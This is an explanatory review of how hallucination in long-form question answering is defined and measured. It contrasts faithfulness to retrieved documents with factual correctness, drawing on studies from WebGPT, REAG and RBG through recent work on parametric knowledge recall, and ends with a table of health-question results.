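The judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the Reddit answers 69% of the time. In the comparison based on references, they preferred WebGPT's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. Both figures measure preference, not how often WebGPT hallucinated. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because their judges found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They describe WebGPT's remaining non-imitative errors as mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information "rather than wild hallucinations". This wording suggests a narrower, everyday sense of "hallucination" as something the model made up.

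### Does the literature support the survey's statement?

The table compares the four studies. WebGPT has two rows because its judges followed two different procedures.

| Study | What the model received | What judges compared the answer with | Name for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (GENQA) | The question and matching facts from a knowledge base | Not stated, but probably the knowledge base | Wrong or incorrect answer |
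| Bi and colleagues (KEAG) | The question, passages and facts from ConceptNet | Not stated | Low correctness |
| Li and colleagues (REAG) | The question and passages | Not stated, but drift is defined by the passage and question, or by a correct answer | Semantic drift |
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT), comparison with human browser users | The question and quotations from the web | The cited references and common knowledge | Unsupported information |
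| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT), comparison with Reddit | The question and quotations from the web | Search results and the judges' own knowledge | Factual inaccuracy |

Ji and colleagues cite only one study, REAG, for the claim that the source in GQA is world knowledge. It is a poor choice because Li and colleagues define drift there as departure from the passage and question, both of which the model receives as input. This definition is much closer to faithfulness than to factuality, and it resembles the usual approach in summarization, which Ji and colleagues were contrasting with GQA.

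The citation is easiest to defend by the other wording, in which an answer drifts from "a correct answer", because "correct" might mean true. Ji and colleagues repeat this wording in section 9.1. But in practice, answers in MS MARCO are judged against gold answers, which people wrote from passages that Bing had found. As the gameplay question shows, a gold answer can repeat a claim from a web page without being a reliable statement about the world.

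Other studies cited in section 9.1 of the survey support the statement better. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether answers were correct without showing them the supporting documents, so the crowdworkers had to rely on what they knew or could find out. The researchers also checked 100 answers themselves, with access to the documents. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) reported that annotators struggled to judge whether technical content was correct.

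The clearest support comes from Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*. Their annotators checked every factual statement in an answer against Wikipedia, other web pages and the gold answer. Dan Su and Pascale Fung worked on both this study and the survey, and the survey's Dow Jones example is an answer from one of the study's experiments. The statement about world knowledge thus describes Su and Fung's practice better than it describes the study the survey cites.

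Checking answers against world knowledge did not produce very reliable ratings. Su and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For factual correctness, kappa was 0.47 when annotators compared the new model with an existing one, but only 0.06 and 0.08 when they compared versions of the new model. For fluency, it was between 0.55 and 0.65 in the same comparisons.

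The survey's word "intrinsic" has less support, because none of these studies reports separate results for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. WebGPT's judges could mark how well supported each claim was, but the researchers trained the model only on the overall preference between two answers. The intrinsic label is therefore Ji and colleagues' interpretation, and it would follow almost automatically from taking world knowledge as the reference.

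The same assumption would explain why Ji and colleagues write in section 9.1 that human ratings of factual correctness measure an answer's faithfulness, although they carefully separate factuality from faithfulness elsewhere. If the world is the source, faithfulness to the source and factuality are the same thing. The survey's statement is thus a fair summary of how several research groups asked people to judge answers, but it cites the wrong study as evidence and applies a category that those groups did not use.

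### Automatic measures borrowed from other tasks

Human ratings are expensive, and Ji and colleagues note that they usually cover only a small sample of answers. Most GQA researchers also reported automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that an answer shares with the gold answer. Krishna and colleagues found ROUGE uninformative for long answers, but *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that the group examined no other automatic measure.

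The flu question shows the weakness of counting shared words. The gold answer is "No, a child under 6 months can't be given a flu vaccine." PALM's false answer, "Yes, a child can get a flu vaccine under 6 months", shares eight of its eleven words with the gold answer, and REAG's correct answer shares nine of its eleven. These two answers have opposite meanings but differ by only one matching word.

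In section 9.2, Ji and colleagues report that no automatic measure of hallucination existed specifically for GQA. They suggest borrowing several from other tasks.

**Learned semantic overlap** uses BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. BERT is trained on examples that people have rated, and it predicts how highly a person would rate the match between the generated answer and the gold answer. A good measure of this kind should accept a paraphrase and penalize the change from "no" to "yes", which word counting mostly misses. Its reference is the gold answer, so it would give a generated answer a higher score for repeating an error in the gold answer.

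**Comparison of extracted facts.** A program extracts facts from both the generated answer and the gold answer. The score is the share of facts in the generated answer that match those in the gold answer. In the earlier invented example, suppose the gold answer is "The Kestrel Bridge closed in 1974 because its main cables had rusted." A system writes that the bridge closed in 1975 because its main cables had rusted and could no longer carry traffic safely. The cause matches but the year does not, so the score is one half.

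The reference is again the gold answer, which has no counterpart to the claim about traffic. The score stays at one half if the program ignores the claim and falls to one third if it counts the claim as an error. Ji and colleagues do not say which they intend. The choice matters for GQA because long answers usually contain many details that a particular gold answer lacks.

**Question-based consistency checks.** Researchers developed these to test whether a summary is faithful to its document. Applied to GQA, they work as follows:

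1. A model turns the generated answer into short questions with their answers. The sentence about the bridge might yield "When did the bridge close?" with the answer "1975".
2. Another model looks for the answer to each question in the source documents. In the passage about the bridge it finds "1974".
3. The program compares the two answers. If they do not match, it treats that part of the generated answer as unfaithful.

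A question about what the cables could no longer do would also fail, because the passage does not mention traffic. The check therefore flags both contradictions and unsupported additions, but does not by itself distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. It uses the source documents as its reference, so it measures faithfulness, and an answer that repeated the passage's claim about flu shots and two-year-olds would pass.

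Ji and colleagues also describe a measure that Su and colleagues designed for GQA. The model writes long answers to questions from existing datasets that have short gold answers, and the measure is the number of long answers that contain the gold answer. Ji and colleagues caution that nobody had verified whether the result agrees with human judgments of faithfulness.

A literal search for the gold answer can misjudge whether a response is correct. In an example from Su and colleagues, the question asks which French ace flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*, a biplane that disappeared in 1927 on a flight from Paris to New York. The gold answer is "Charles Eugène", which is only part of the pilot's full name. Their model correctly named him as Charles Nungesser, but a literal search would count this as a failure because the text does not contain "Charles Eugène". The search could also accept a long answer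 that includes the right name but surrounds it with false statements.

All of these measures compare an answer with either a gold answer or the source documents, and none uses other evidence about the world. Researchers who adopted them would have measured something different from what the survey's statement describes. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that each measure covers only one aspect of hallucination and called for new measures that cover several. They also noted that no GQA dataset had labels for hallucinated content, which left researchers without a direct way to test whether a measure worked.

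### What replaced these methods

General-purpose language models have since replaced specialized ones such as GENQA, KEAG and REAG. Chatbots now routinely search the web and cite pages, as WebGPT did experimentally. Evaluation has also become more detailed. The FActScore method of Min and colleagues checks each atomic claim in a text separately, so an error such as "French writer" counts even when the rest of the answer is right.

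Language models now also do much of the rating that crowdworkers used to do. *LFQA-HP-1M* includes prompts for a model to score an answer's fluency from 1 to 3 and its relevance from 1 to 5. Neither scale measures whether the answer is true, so PALM's answer about the flu vaccine could receive full marks on both because it is easy to read and directly addresses the question.

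## Parametric knowledge and answers that ignore retrieved documents

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The model uses it to write an answer. It is easy to confuse with world knowledge, which a judge uses to check that answer.

Parametric knowledge and world knowledge overlap, but neither contains the other, because every model lacks some facts and has stored some errors. "Knowledge" is therefore a loose word for what the weights contain. In the Cracker Barrel example, the figure of 639 restaurants was part of the model's parametric knowledge even though it was out of date. Parametric knowledge includes what the model picked up at any stage of training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, changes the weights just as the earlier pretraining on general text does.

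Developers add a search step partly so that answers depend less on parametric knowledge. This works only if the model uses the documents it receives, and a system can score well without using them.

### Closed-book question answering

The term "closed-book question answering" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, who compared the task to an exam that students take without their books. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on questions and short answers from existing datasets, without the accompanying documents. Larger versions of T5 did better, with accuracy on the TriviaQA test set rising from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. Extra training on filling in names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia sentences raised it to 60.5%.

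On Natural Questions, the same model scored 34.8%, while the best system that could search for documents scored 41.5%. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of the Natural Questions answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 93 (62%) were real errors. Another 20 were correct but worded differently from the gold answer, and 20 more were correct but missing from the dataset. The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. For example, T5 named James Brokenshire as the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, but the gold answer was Karen Bradley, who succeeded him in January 2018. Allowing for such cases, the researchers estimated the model's accuracy at 57.8%.

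They also saw a risk in this way of answering. A system that searches can usually show which document it used, but T5 gave no indication of where its answers came from and, in their words, "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Training also does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reported that BART, a similar model, had trouble retaining details and using those it did retain to answer questions.

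### Replacing the documents with random ones

ELI5 is a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of things such as how jellyfish function without brains. The version that Krishna and colleagues used has 272,634 training examples, 1,507 validation examples and 600 test examples. Each question has an average of about 12 gold answers, all written by Reddit users.

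Their system has two parts:

1. **The retriever**, C-REALM, represents the question and every paragraph of Wikipedia as vectors of 128 numbers, and returns the seven paragraphs whose vectors best match the question's.
2. **The generator**, a Routing Transformer with 486 million parameters, reads those paragraphs and the question and writes the answer. The researchers pretrained it on about 28,000 books published before 1919, to encourage long and coherent text, and then fine-tuned it on ELI5.

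ELI5 does not indicate which Wikipedia paragraphs are relevant to the training questions, so Krishna and colleagues trained the retriever on the gold answers instead. For a question with vector qᵢ and an answer with vector aᵢ, the loss is

−log [ exp(qᵢ · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · aⱼ) ]

where the sum covers all the answers in a batch of 12,288. The loss is small when the question's vector is much closer to its own answer than to the others. The researchers expected this to carry over to Wikipedia because its paragraphs are about as long as the answers.

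In April 2021 the system led the public leaderboard for ELI5, which scored answers with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the generated answer and the gold answer, even if other words come in between. The score combines the fraction of each answer that this sequence makes up. If the gold answer is "The bridge closed in 1974 because its cables had rusted" and a system writes "The bridge closed because inspectors found rust in its cables", the longest shared sequence is "the bridge closed because its cables". That is six of the ten words in each sentence, so the score is 60 out of 100. An answer that copied the gold answer but changed the year to 1947 would score 90.

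Krishna and colleagues tested whether the generator was using the retrieved paragraphs by replacing them with random Wikipedia paragraphs at test time. They also asked volunteers whether the system answered the question better with the retrieved paragraphs or the random ones, and repeated the comparison with a setting that makes the generator's word choice more varied.

| Measure | Retrieved paragraphs | Random paragraphs |
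|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 |
| Share of the answer's words found in the retrieved paragraphs | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Judges' preference, less varied wording | 40% | 33% |
| Judges' preference, more varied wording | 31% | 37% |

The remaining judgments were ties. The version with random paragraphs was not given the retrieved ones, yet its answers shared almost as many words with them. Common words such as "the" account for part of the overlap, but the figures were still close (34.4% and 31.7%) when the researchers counted only nouns, names and numbers that were not in the question. The retriever's mistakes don't explain the result either. For about 23% of the questions, the retriever had found a page that annotators considered relevant, and on those questions the random paragraphs gave a slightly higher ROUGE-L score (23.91 against 23.74).

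The volunteers' ratings of factual correctness are less conclusive. With the less varied wording, they judged the answer based on retrieved paragraphs more correct ten times and the answer based on random paragraphs more correct twice, with nine ties. With the more varied wording, they favored the random paragraphs by 29 to 23, with 30 ties. Krishna and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the smaller sample of 21 comparisons. The retrieved paragraphs could have made the answers somewhat more accurate in that setting, but the experiment could not show it.

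### How much the scores can show

ROUGE-L alone would be poor evidence that the documents made no difference. When Krishna and colleagues repeated each test question five times and submitted that as the answer, it scored 16.9, while RAG, a well-known system that retrieves documents, scored 14.1. A random training-set answer, written for a different question, scored 15.5. The longest human answer to each validation question scored 21.2 on average when compared with the other human answers. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4 on those questions, although volunteers preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%.

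ROUGE-L ranks a repeated question above a real system and could easily miss a gain in accuracy, so the volunteers' judgments matter more than the small change in ROUGE-L. Those judgments also have problems. Most of the 20 volunteers were computer science graduate students, and they were often unfamiliar with the subject of the question. They could use a search engine but spent only about two minutes on each pair of answers. Many answers were partly right and then contradicted or repeated themselves. One described oxygen as the fuel in a fire, when oxygen is what the fuel reacts with. A reader has to catch such an error in a fluent paragraph, and the other answer in the pair may contain several more.

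### Where the answers came from

If the generator was not using the documents, it must have been relying on parametric knowledge. The books it had learned to write from are an unlikely source for some of that knowledge. They were published before 1919, yet the generator could explain that a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields, can protect electronics from solar flares.

Fine-tuning is the most likely alternative source of the answers. The researchers took 300 validation questions, used their retriever to find the seven most similar training questions for each, and had crowdworkers compare them. Of the validation questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic. The system could therefore have learned many of the answers, or at least the facts in them, from the training set.

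The training details fit this explanation. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned the generator for 100,000 steps in batches of 128 examples, or about 47 passes through the training set. They trained it to predict Reddit users' answers but not the Wikipedia paragraphs. This gave the generator many chances to memorize the answers but did not directly reward memorizing Wikipedia.

However, the system did no worse on questions without a paraphrase. In the sample the crowdworkers labeled, it scored 24.8 ROUGE-L on those questions and 24.3 on the rest. Only 53 questions lacked a paraphrase, and ROUGE-L may have missed a real difference, but the result is evidence against the idea that the system was mainly repeating memorized answers to the same questions. It may have learned facts from related questions instead.

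Krishna and colleagues suggest that the generator ignored the paragraphs partly because the gold answers had little in common with them. Reddit users wrote those answers without seeing what C-REALM would later retrieve. If the paragraphs rarely helped the generator predict an answer, training would have done little to teach it to use them.

The control therefore shows that the documents had little effect on the average quality of this system's answers. The answers could still be true, because a model can state a fact correctly from its weights. Whether the system read anything doesn't matter to a judge who checks answers against world knowledge. If the judge checks against the documents instead, any support they give to an answer that came from the weights is largely a coincidence.

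Later models that had not been fine-tuned on ELI5 responded differently to retrieved documents. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a smaller open model, 271 ELI5 questions with relevant documents, random documents or none. Relevant documents changed the answers considerably, while answers with random documents were similar to those with none. Chen and colleagues think the earlier system relied on its parametric knowledge because it rarely saw relevant documents during fine-tuning and could memorize answers from the overlapping training set.

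Even so, these models' answers were not limited to the documents. When three models received the same documents, annotators found no support for 3% of WebGPT's sentences, 11% of GPT-3.5's and 32% of Alpaca's. Only WebGPT had been fine-tuned to answer from documents. When GPT-3.5 answered without documents, the ones WebGPT had collected still supported 22% of its sentences. A document can therefore support a sentence that the model did not take from it.

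### RBG and the attempt to make models use their evidence

Su and colleagues designed RBG ("Read Before Generate") to base its answers more firmly on retrieved documents. It adds a reader, a model trained to find answers in passages, to a generator based on BART:

1. A retriever finds Wikipedia passages that match the question.
2. The reader estimates how likely each word is to begin or end a useful piece of evidence. It adds up these probabilities within each sentence to give the sentence an evidence score.
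3. The generator writes the answer word by word. For each word w it combines two probabilities:

P(w) = p · P_gen(w) + (1 − p) · P_read(w)

P_gen is the generator's own prediction. P_read is higher for words that occur in sentences with high evidence scores. The model sets p separately for each word, so it can write some words freely and copy others from the evidence. GENQA used a similar switch to choose between its ordinary vocabulary and its knowledge base.

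Su and colleagues also added a pretraining task for RBG. They took a million Wikipedia sentences that each contained at least one fact from a knowledge base, blanked out 30% of the words, and retrieved other documents on the same subject. The model had to restore the missing words, and it could find missing facts in the documents instead of relying on its weights.

When the researchers replaced RBG's documents with random ones, its ROUGE-L score fell from 24.72 to 22.84. This 1.88-point drop is more than eight times the 0.22-point drop in Krishna and colleagues' control. With random documents, RBG scored below a BART model that received no documents (23.26), which suggests that the irrelevant text made its answers worse.

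The two controls used different datasets, so comparing them does not establish that RBG solved the problem. Su and colleagues ran theirs on MS MARCO, and Wikipedia covers its questions better than those in ELI5. On MS MARCO, RBG's ROUGE-L rose to 27.96 for the 1,001 questions with the best-matching documents. On ELI5 it rose only from 26.35 to 26.96, and just 72 questions met the same standard. Part of the difference between the controls may therefore come from the questions rather than the system's design.

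The ROUGE-L scores also give little sign that the reader and the extra pretraining were responsible. With both removed, the system scored 24.64, only 0.08 points lower. This reduced system is essentially FiD, an existing method that encodes each document separately and combines them as it writes. FiD may have depended on its documents just as much, but Su and colleagues do not report testing it with random documents.

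Human judges saw a much larger difference. On factual correctness, they preferred RBG for 62% of the questions and FiD for 4%, with ties on the rest. They also preferred the versions with the reader (45% to 25%) and with the extra pretraining (47% to 23%), though they hardly agreed with one another in these two comparisons. The result against FiD is the best evidence that RBG made answers more accurate, but it does not show whether the model took those answers from the documents.

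The same is true of short-answer recall, which Su and colleagues proposed as a measure of faithfulness. It is the share of long answers that contain the short gold answer. On Natural Questions, RBG and FiD tied at 43.93%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document, RBG scored 23.36% and FiD 22.94%. BART, which had no documents to use, scored 10.44% on Natural Questions and 9.13% on HotpotQA. A model that had memorized every gold answer could get a perfect score while ignoring the retrieved documents. Short-answer recall is therefore a rough test of factuality, and it does not show the advantage that the judges saw in RBG.

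### What recent models can and cannot recall

Language models now store far more knowledge in their parameters than T5 did, but they still cannot always produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguishes facts that a model has *encoded* from facts that it *knows*, and tests for both using only the model's output.

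To test encoding, they give the model the Wikipedia text that comes before the fact and ask it to continue the passage or to answer a question about it. To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the text. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question q eight times, and g(q) is the share of its gradable answers that are correct. If E is the set of encoding tasks for a fact and K the set of knowledge questions, then

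- the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **at least one** q in E;
- the model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **every** q in K.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly, and 11–12% even when they could "think" by writing out intermediate text before answering. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

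Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge follows from the definitions, since it is easier to pass one test out of two than all four. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99.75% of the facts but know only 81% of them. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. A gap also remains when each type of question is considered separately. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for most models. This suggests the models had stored the connection but could not produce the answer unaided.

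These results complicate the definition of parametric knowledge, because what a model "can state" depends on the prompt. A model may answer a closed-book question wrongly even though the fact is in its weights, and state the fact only when it is continuing an encyclopedia article.

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking helps with simple questions that need no chain of reasoning. However, a model can invent facts while thinking, and its final answer is then more likely to be hallucinated. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best retrieves their stored knowledge, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

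### Documents that do not contain the answer

Whether a recent model falls back on parametric knowledge depends on the model and its instructions. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the passages it received and to reply "Not enough information" otherwise. Given true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. In a closed-book test, it answered correctly in 83.7% of the same runs, so it had much of the information but did not use it. The study covers only 37 different questions and one small model, but the model's behavior was the opposite of what Krishna and colleagues saw.

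Some models follow such an instruction less strictly. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. A typical text said only that the person had joined a community choir. The models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, and the correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used that figure's name than when it used an invented one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

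Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so a check against world knowledge would have passed nearly all of them. The task was labeling, not question answering, but a GQA system faces the same choice when its documents lack the answer. A sentence reminding the model that the person was not the famous one eliminated the effect. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models similarly tended to answer from memory when a document lacked the evidence, but the result was not statistically significant.

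Unrelated text can also change a model's behavior, which affects any control that uses random documents. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a capital city, followed by a question about it. Inserting a biology passage between the two made some models up to 63.8 percentage points more likely to repeat the statement and others up to 38.8 points more likely to ignore it. A lower score with random documents can therefore mean that the model had been using the real ones, that the irrelevant text disrupted it, or both. Testing the model with no documents as well helps to separate these explanations.

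Small models may be unable to use a document even when it contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model passages containing the gold answers to questions it had failed closed-book, and it answered only 14.6% of those questions correctly. It also got wrong 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Most of its errors had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and Pandey concludes that the model was ignoring it.

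The passages may be part of the reason. Pandey found them by searching for the words of the gold answer in a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia. This search succeeded for 75.6% of the questions, while the best ordinary retriever found a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for only 22.9%. Many of the passages probably contained the right name or date by chance, in a text about something else, and it would have been sensible for a model to ignore them.

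### Training a model to recall less

Developers can try to prevent a model from memorizing facts instead of teaching it to read more carefully. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in their training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can follow who does what without building up facts about anyone in particular. They left dates and numbers unchanged. Their name-detection program missed 10–13% of names.

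The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the text with placeholders, and kept everything else the same. The models have between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on each benchmark, the "knowledgeless" model receives questions and documents with placeholders, and a program restores the real names in its answer. The results below are for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first two rows and 10 billion in the other three.

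| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, closed-book | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims), with retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

Cohen and colleagues report the same average closed-book accuracy, 2.9%, whether the questions used placeholders such as "PERSON74" or real names, so unanswerable placeholders alone do not explain the low score. The suppression of parametric knowledge depends on training from scratch. When they continued training a standard model with placeholders, closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

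With retrieved passages, the knowledgeless model scored about 26% higher than the standard model on Natural Questions and 20% higher on TriviaQA. Cohen and colleagues describe gains of 20–25% across all the datasets, but the gain on FEVER was only about 6%. Some of the improvement may also come from the placeholders, which mark every name in a passage as a person, a place or an organization. On FEVER, the knowledgeless model's score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when it was given ordinary text.

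The experiment supports the idea that parametric knowledge interferes with the use of documents, at least in small models. This is much less certain for a leading chatbot, which is trained on far more than 20 billion tokens of text. The researchers acknowledge that such a model would also lose its ability to answer when a search finds nothing useful.

Removing most parametric knowledge does not eliminate hallucination either. When searching Wikipedia was optional for both models, 21.5% of the standard model's answers on Natural Questions were unsupported, compared with 13.2% of the knowledgeless model's. A model that can recall almost nothing about named people and places can still misread a passage or combine its details wrongly.

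## When the retrieved documents and the facts disagree

Once a system retrieves documents, a judge can check its answer against those documents or against the facts. The two checks give different results when a document is wrong or out of date, and when the model adds something true that the documents lack.

### Four combinations

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) applies both checks to each atomic claim in an answer. A claim can pass both, either one alone, or neither.

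The table gives an example of each. The knuckles example is a hypothetical case from *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The others are model outputs from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha and colleagues, 2023).

| Claim | Example | Hallucination if the documents are the reference? | Hallucination if the facts are the reference? |
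|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | One Direction are from London, as the passage indicates | No | No |
| Supported and false | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, copied from a passage that repeats the myth | No | Yes |
| Unsupported and true | One Direction are from Mullingar, which the passage does not mention | Yes | No |
| Unsupported and false | Graphite replaced lead in pencils in 1835, although the passage explains that pencils never contained lead | Yes | Yes |

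The Mullingar claim is only loosely true, since the Irish town is home to one member of the band. "Unsupported" also covers both answers that contradict their passage, like the pencil answer, and answers that only add information missing from it, like the Mullingar claim.

The two definitions disagree about the middle rows. RAGTruth, a dataset that Niu and colleagues published in 2024, follows the faithfulness definition. It contains answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data written by six language models. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicts with the supplied context or lacks support in it. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* points out, a true statement can therefore count as hallucinated. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that only factual errors should count.

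Some outputs fit none of the four rows. Fadeeva and colleagues discarded claims that nobody could verify. A model may also decline to answer, and so make no claim about the subject. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering for businesses, allows a response to be faithful but incorrect if it acknowledges missing evidence when the question did have an answer.

### The sales tax in California

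One of the test questions for REAG, the model trained to mark its evidence, was "what is the sales tax in california". The passage is about the city of Modesto, and it describes the city's rate of 7.625% as "lower than average for California (8%)". REAG gave the gold answer, 8%. PALM, the baseline, answered 7.625%, which Li and colleagues call "incorrect and useless".

The state's tax agency, the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA), gives a different figure. Its *Look up sales tax rates*, last updated in June 2026, lists the statewide rate as 7.25%. If the question is about that rate, the three answers compare as follows.

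| Answer | Checked against the passage | Checked against the statewide rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (gold answer and REAG) | Supported, if "the sales tax" means the average | False |
| 7.25% | Unsupported | True |
| 7.625% (PALM) | Unsupported, because it is Modesto's rate | False |

PALM's answer, the third, is a hallucination under both a faithfulness definition and a factuality definition. The first answer is a hallucination only under a factuality definition, and the second only under a faithfulness definition. A grader who used the gold answer would mark the current rate wrong.

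PALM's figure appears in the passage, so a program that only searched for the number would accept it, but PALM attached the number to the wrong place. "The sales tax in Modesto is 7.625%" would have been faithful to the passage, but it would not have answered the question, and it is no longer true. CDTFA's *California City and County Sales and Use Tax Rates* (2026) lists Modesto's rate as 8.875% for April to June 2026.

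The passage's age explains only part of the disagreement. *California state sales tax rate change, January 2017* (Cole, 2016) lists the statewide rate as 7.5% from 2013 through 2016. Adding a local tax of 0.125% would give exactly 7.625%, so the passage probably dates from those years, but the statewide rate was not 8% then either.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the question. Most places in California add local taxes to the statewide rate, so a shopper usually pays more than 7.25%. California's Legislative Analyst's Office notes that any single figure for the whole state depends on how much weight each area gets. It weighted areas by population and got an average of about 8.5% in May 2015. Another weighting might have produced the passage's 8%. A judge who uses the facts as the reference therefore has to decide which rate the user wanted, as well as the date. The passage's average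 and the statewide rate can both be right, so "7.25%" does not contradict the passage. It is an extrinsic hallucination in the survey's terms when the passage is the source.

### Scoring the two separately

Adlakha and colleagues gave four then-current models questions from three datasets, along with passages from Wikipedia. Annotators judged 961 of 1,200 answers correct. They also judged a separate sample of 544 answers for which the models had received a relevant passage. The passage fully supported 85.3% of these answers, partly supported 9%, and did not support 5.7%. Because the samples were separate, they do not show how many answers were, for example, correct but unsupported.

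For the full datasets, Adlakha and colleagues measured correctness as the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and faithfulness as the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored higher than Flan-T5, a Google model, on correctness (58.0 against 54.0) but much lower on faithfulness (65.5 against 94.0). The researchers describe this as a trade-off.

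The evidence for a trade-off is mixed. On HotpotQA, Flan-T5 scored highest of the four models on both measures. The faithfulness score also drops when a model paraphrases supported information, and GPT-3.5 wrote much wordier answers than Flan-T5. The faithfulness score's correlation with the annotators' judgments was only about 0.5.

Fadeeva and colleagues labeled the same claims for both properties. They had small open models answer 76 questions using Wikipedia passages, including the 44 RAGTruth questions that had produced the most hallucinated claims. GPT-4o, with access to web search, labeled each claim first. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so the researchers reviewed every claim with one of those two labels by hand. This review raised label accuracy from 78% to 91% for one model's answers.

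They then used the distinction to estimate whether a claim c is true:

P(c is true) = P(c is faithful) · P(c is true | faithful) + P(c is unfaithful) · P(c is true | unfaithful)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the documents support a claim, and that the claim has a 90% chance of being true if they do and a 70% chance if they don't. The claim's overall chance of being true is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, even though the documents probably don't support it. For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the chance that an unsupported claim is true by removing the documents and measuring the probability the model assigns to the claim's words. This estimate draws on the model's parametric knowledge. They report that the method detects factual errors more accurately than existing ones.

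Faithfulness and factuality scores are not always independent. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, calculates both in the same way, by checking each claim in an answer against evidence. It checks faithfulness against the text the model received, and factuality against evidence from a knowledge base that the researchers assume contains the relevant world knowledge. They search this knowledge base with the same retrieval method as the answering system. If it contains the same error as the text the model received, a false answer could score well on both.

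### When a document contradicts what the model knows

Krishna and colleagues tested whether a system used its documents at all by giving it random passages. Later researchers gave models relevant but false documents, so a model could not both follow the document and answer correctly.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 cases based on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each case has an answer backed by scientific evidence, one document that supports that answer and one that contradicts it. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the scientific evidence.

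| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 |
| Correct one only | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Incorrect one only | 64.5 | 42.3 |
| Correct one, then incorrect one | 94.5 | 83.3 |
| Incorrect one, then correct one | 81.1 | 78.8 |

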